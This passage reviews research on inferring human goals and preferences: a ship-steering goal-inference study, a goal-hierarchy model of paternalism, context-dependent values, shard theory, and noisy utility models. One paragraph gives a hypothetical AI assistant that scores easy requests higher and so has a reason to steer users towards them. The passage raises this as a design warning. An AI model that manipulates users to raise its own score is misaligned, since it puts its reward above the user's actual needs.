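With enough added information, computers can infer goals fairly well. In *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, Anderson Fitch and Peter Kvam had 79 people steer a ship around a screen for up to ten seconds at a time. They told each player to collide with a second, computer-controlled ship, to keep away from it, or to stay close without touching it. They then trained neural networks on recordings of most of the players, labeled with the correct goals, and tested the networks on the eight players with the highest scores.

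Another 281 people watched clips of the same eight players and named the right goal about 64% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The best network, which combined simple statistics about the ships' movements with estimates from a model based on approach–avoidance theory, was right 72% of the time. Its advantage was modest, and people and networks differed little overall when compared at the same moments in a game.

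A player who repeatedly tries and fails to hit the other ship moves much like one who wants to stay near it. A network that saw only the ships' positions often seemed to confuse the two in longer rounds, and Fitch and Kvam suspect that people sometimes did too. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because lack of skill looked like a different goal.

Fitch and Kvam could check the networks' answers because they had assigned the goals themselves. The networks had only three possible goals to choose from and were trained on thousands of labelled examples. Nobody has such labels for terminal goals. The players also earned a bonus for their points, so even a perfect network would have identified only an instrumental goal.

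### Preferences that come from goals

Krautwurm and Wichardt base an economic model on the hierarchy claim. They assume that each person has several terminal goals, such as social connection and a long and healthy life, and that these are too complicated to apply directly to everyday choices. People therefore set themselves simpler instrumental goals, such as eating more vegetables, and the situation determines how much weight each one gets. In their example, Alfons generally eats well, but when he is with friends who like fast food, he prefers it and eats it too.

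If every choice reveals what Alfons prefers, an economist has no basis for calling any of them a mistake. Krautwurm and Wichardt can compare a single choice with his choices across many situations, which they regard as better evidence of his terminal goals. If he usually chooses healthy food but takes cake when he is hungry and distracted, a cafeteria could put the salad where he will see it first. They argue that this kind of paternalism could help him achieve his own aims without imposing anyone else's.

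A long-run pattern shows what someone usually does, but not for what purpose. A man who has smoked at every break for twenty years might seem, by this method, to have little interest in his health. Averaging also can't separate a desire for training from a desire for promotion if the two come together in every situation. The evidence for the hierarchy is also weaker than the model needs. Krautwurm and Wichardt cite the taxonomy by Talevich and colleagues, but that study sorted motives by similarity, not by whether one was a means to another.

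Krautwurm and Wichardt could reply that they only claim successful paternalism is possible in theory. They accept that policymakers may misjudge people's goals, that people may resent interference, and that one policy won't suit everyone. They also accept that eating with friends isn't simply a mistake, since it serves Alfons's goal of social connection. These limits are sensible, but the policymaker would still need the kind of experiment that separates a means from its end.

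### Values that depend on the setting

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values. On their account, someone evaluates her options by several standards, such as whether they are helpful or beautiful, then tries to weigh the results against each other before deciding. How she weighs them depends on the context, and sometimes she can't. The nurse might have one scale for comparing shifts and another for planning weekends with her daughter, but no settled rate for trading shifts against weekends.

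She may have no rate of exchange even though, as a critic could point out, she does choose when a shift clashes with the school play. The roster forces her to do something, and she may do it without judging it to be better, so she could choose differently next time without having changed her mind. A better objection is that the weighing step could explain any choice if it changed freely with context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a useful representation of preferences has to be compact, so they too would have to say in advance which contexts matter.

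They also warn against adding up a separate utility function for each context. Suppose an AI assistant scores 10 for every easy request it fulfils and 4 for every hard one. If it maximises its total, it has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests. They suggest giving such an assistant preferences only between outcomes that involve the same series of requests, but admit that nobody yet knows how to build this on a large scale. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, instead of satisfying anyone's preferences as fully as possible.

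Quintin Pope and Alex Turner make values depend even more on context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes their idea that values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and particular situations activate. For example, enjoying a friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit, and similar situations later bring those thoughts back. The nurse could have one shard that is strong on the ward and another that is strong at home.

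This is a plausible account of how some values begin, and it would explain why a person's priorities shift with her surroundings. But without a rule for how active influences combine, it could fit any choice. The theory also has to explain why the nurse's monthly payment for school fees goes out whether or not she is thinking of her daughter. A supporter could answer that an influence can lead someone to plan for times when it will be inactive. People also have a reason to reconcile influences that interfere with each other. If worrying about her daughter makes the nurse slow at work, and working late makes her miss bedtime, a settled compromise could serve both concerns better. Enough such compromises might leave her with something close to a utility function, though the theory doesn't guarantee it.

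### Utility as an approximation

Defenders of utility models can grant most of this and reply that a model needn't be exactly true to be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call the assumption that people maximise their preferences "wildly successful" in economics. Stable circular preferences are also uncommon, even in experiments designed to produce them. To allow for occasional inconsistency, many computer scientists assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the most common version, the probability of choosing option c is proportional to

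exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. If one option has a utility of 2 and another has 1, she picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and 95% of the time when β is 3.

This works well if mistakes are random, but many aren't. Suppose the nurse always underestimates the traffic and reaches her class ten minutes late. Random errors would make her early about as often as late, so the model would attribute her lateness to a preference for missing the beginning. The modeller can add a tendency to underestimate journeys, but has to know about it first or make assumptions that let the model estimate it.

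Other defenders say a utility function describes what someone would prefer if she were consistent and well informed. This is reasonable when she would recognise her own mistakes, as she would if she saw how long the journey took. It is less helpful when she has no settled preference. The woman choosing between political freedom and material security could come to prefer either without contradicting any judgement she has made. Two different utility functions would then fit her judgements equally well, and an adviser who used one of them would be making the decision for her.
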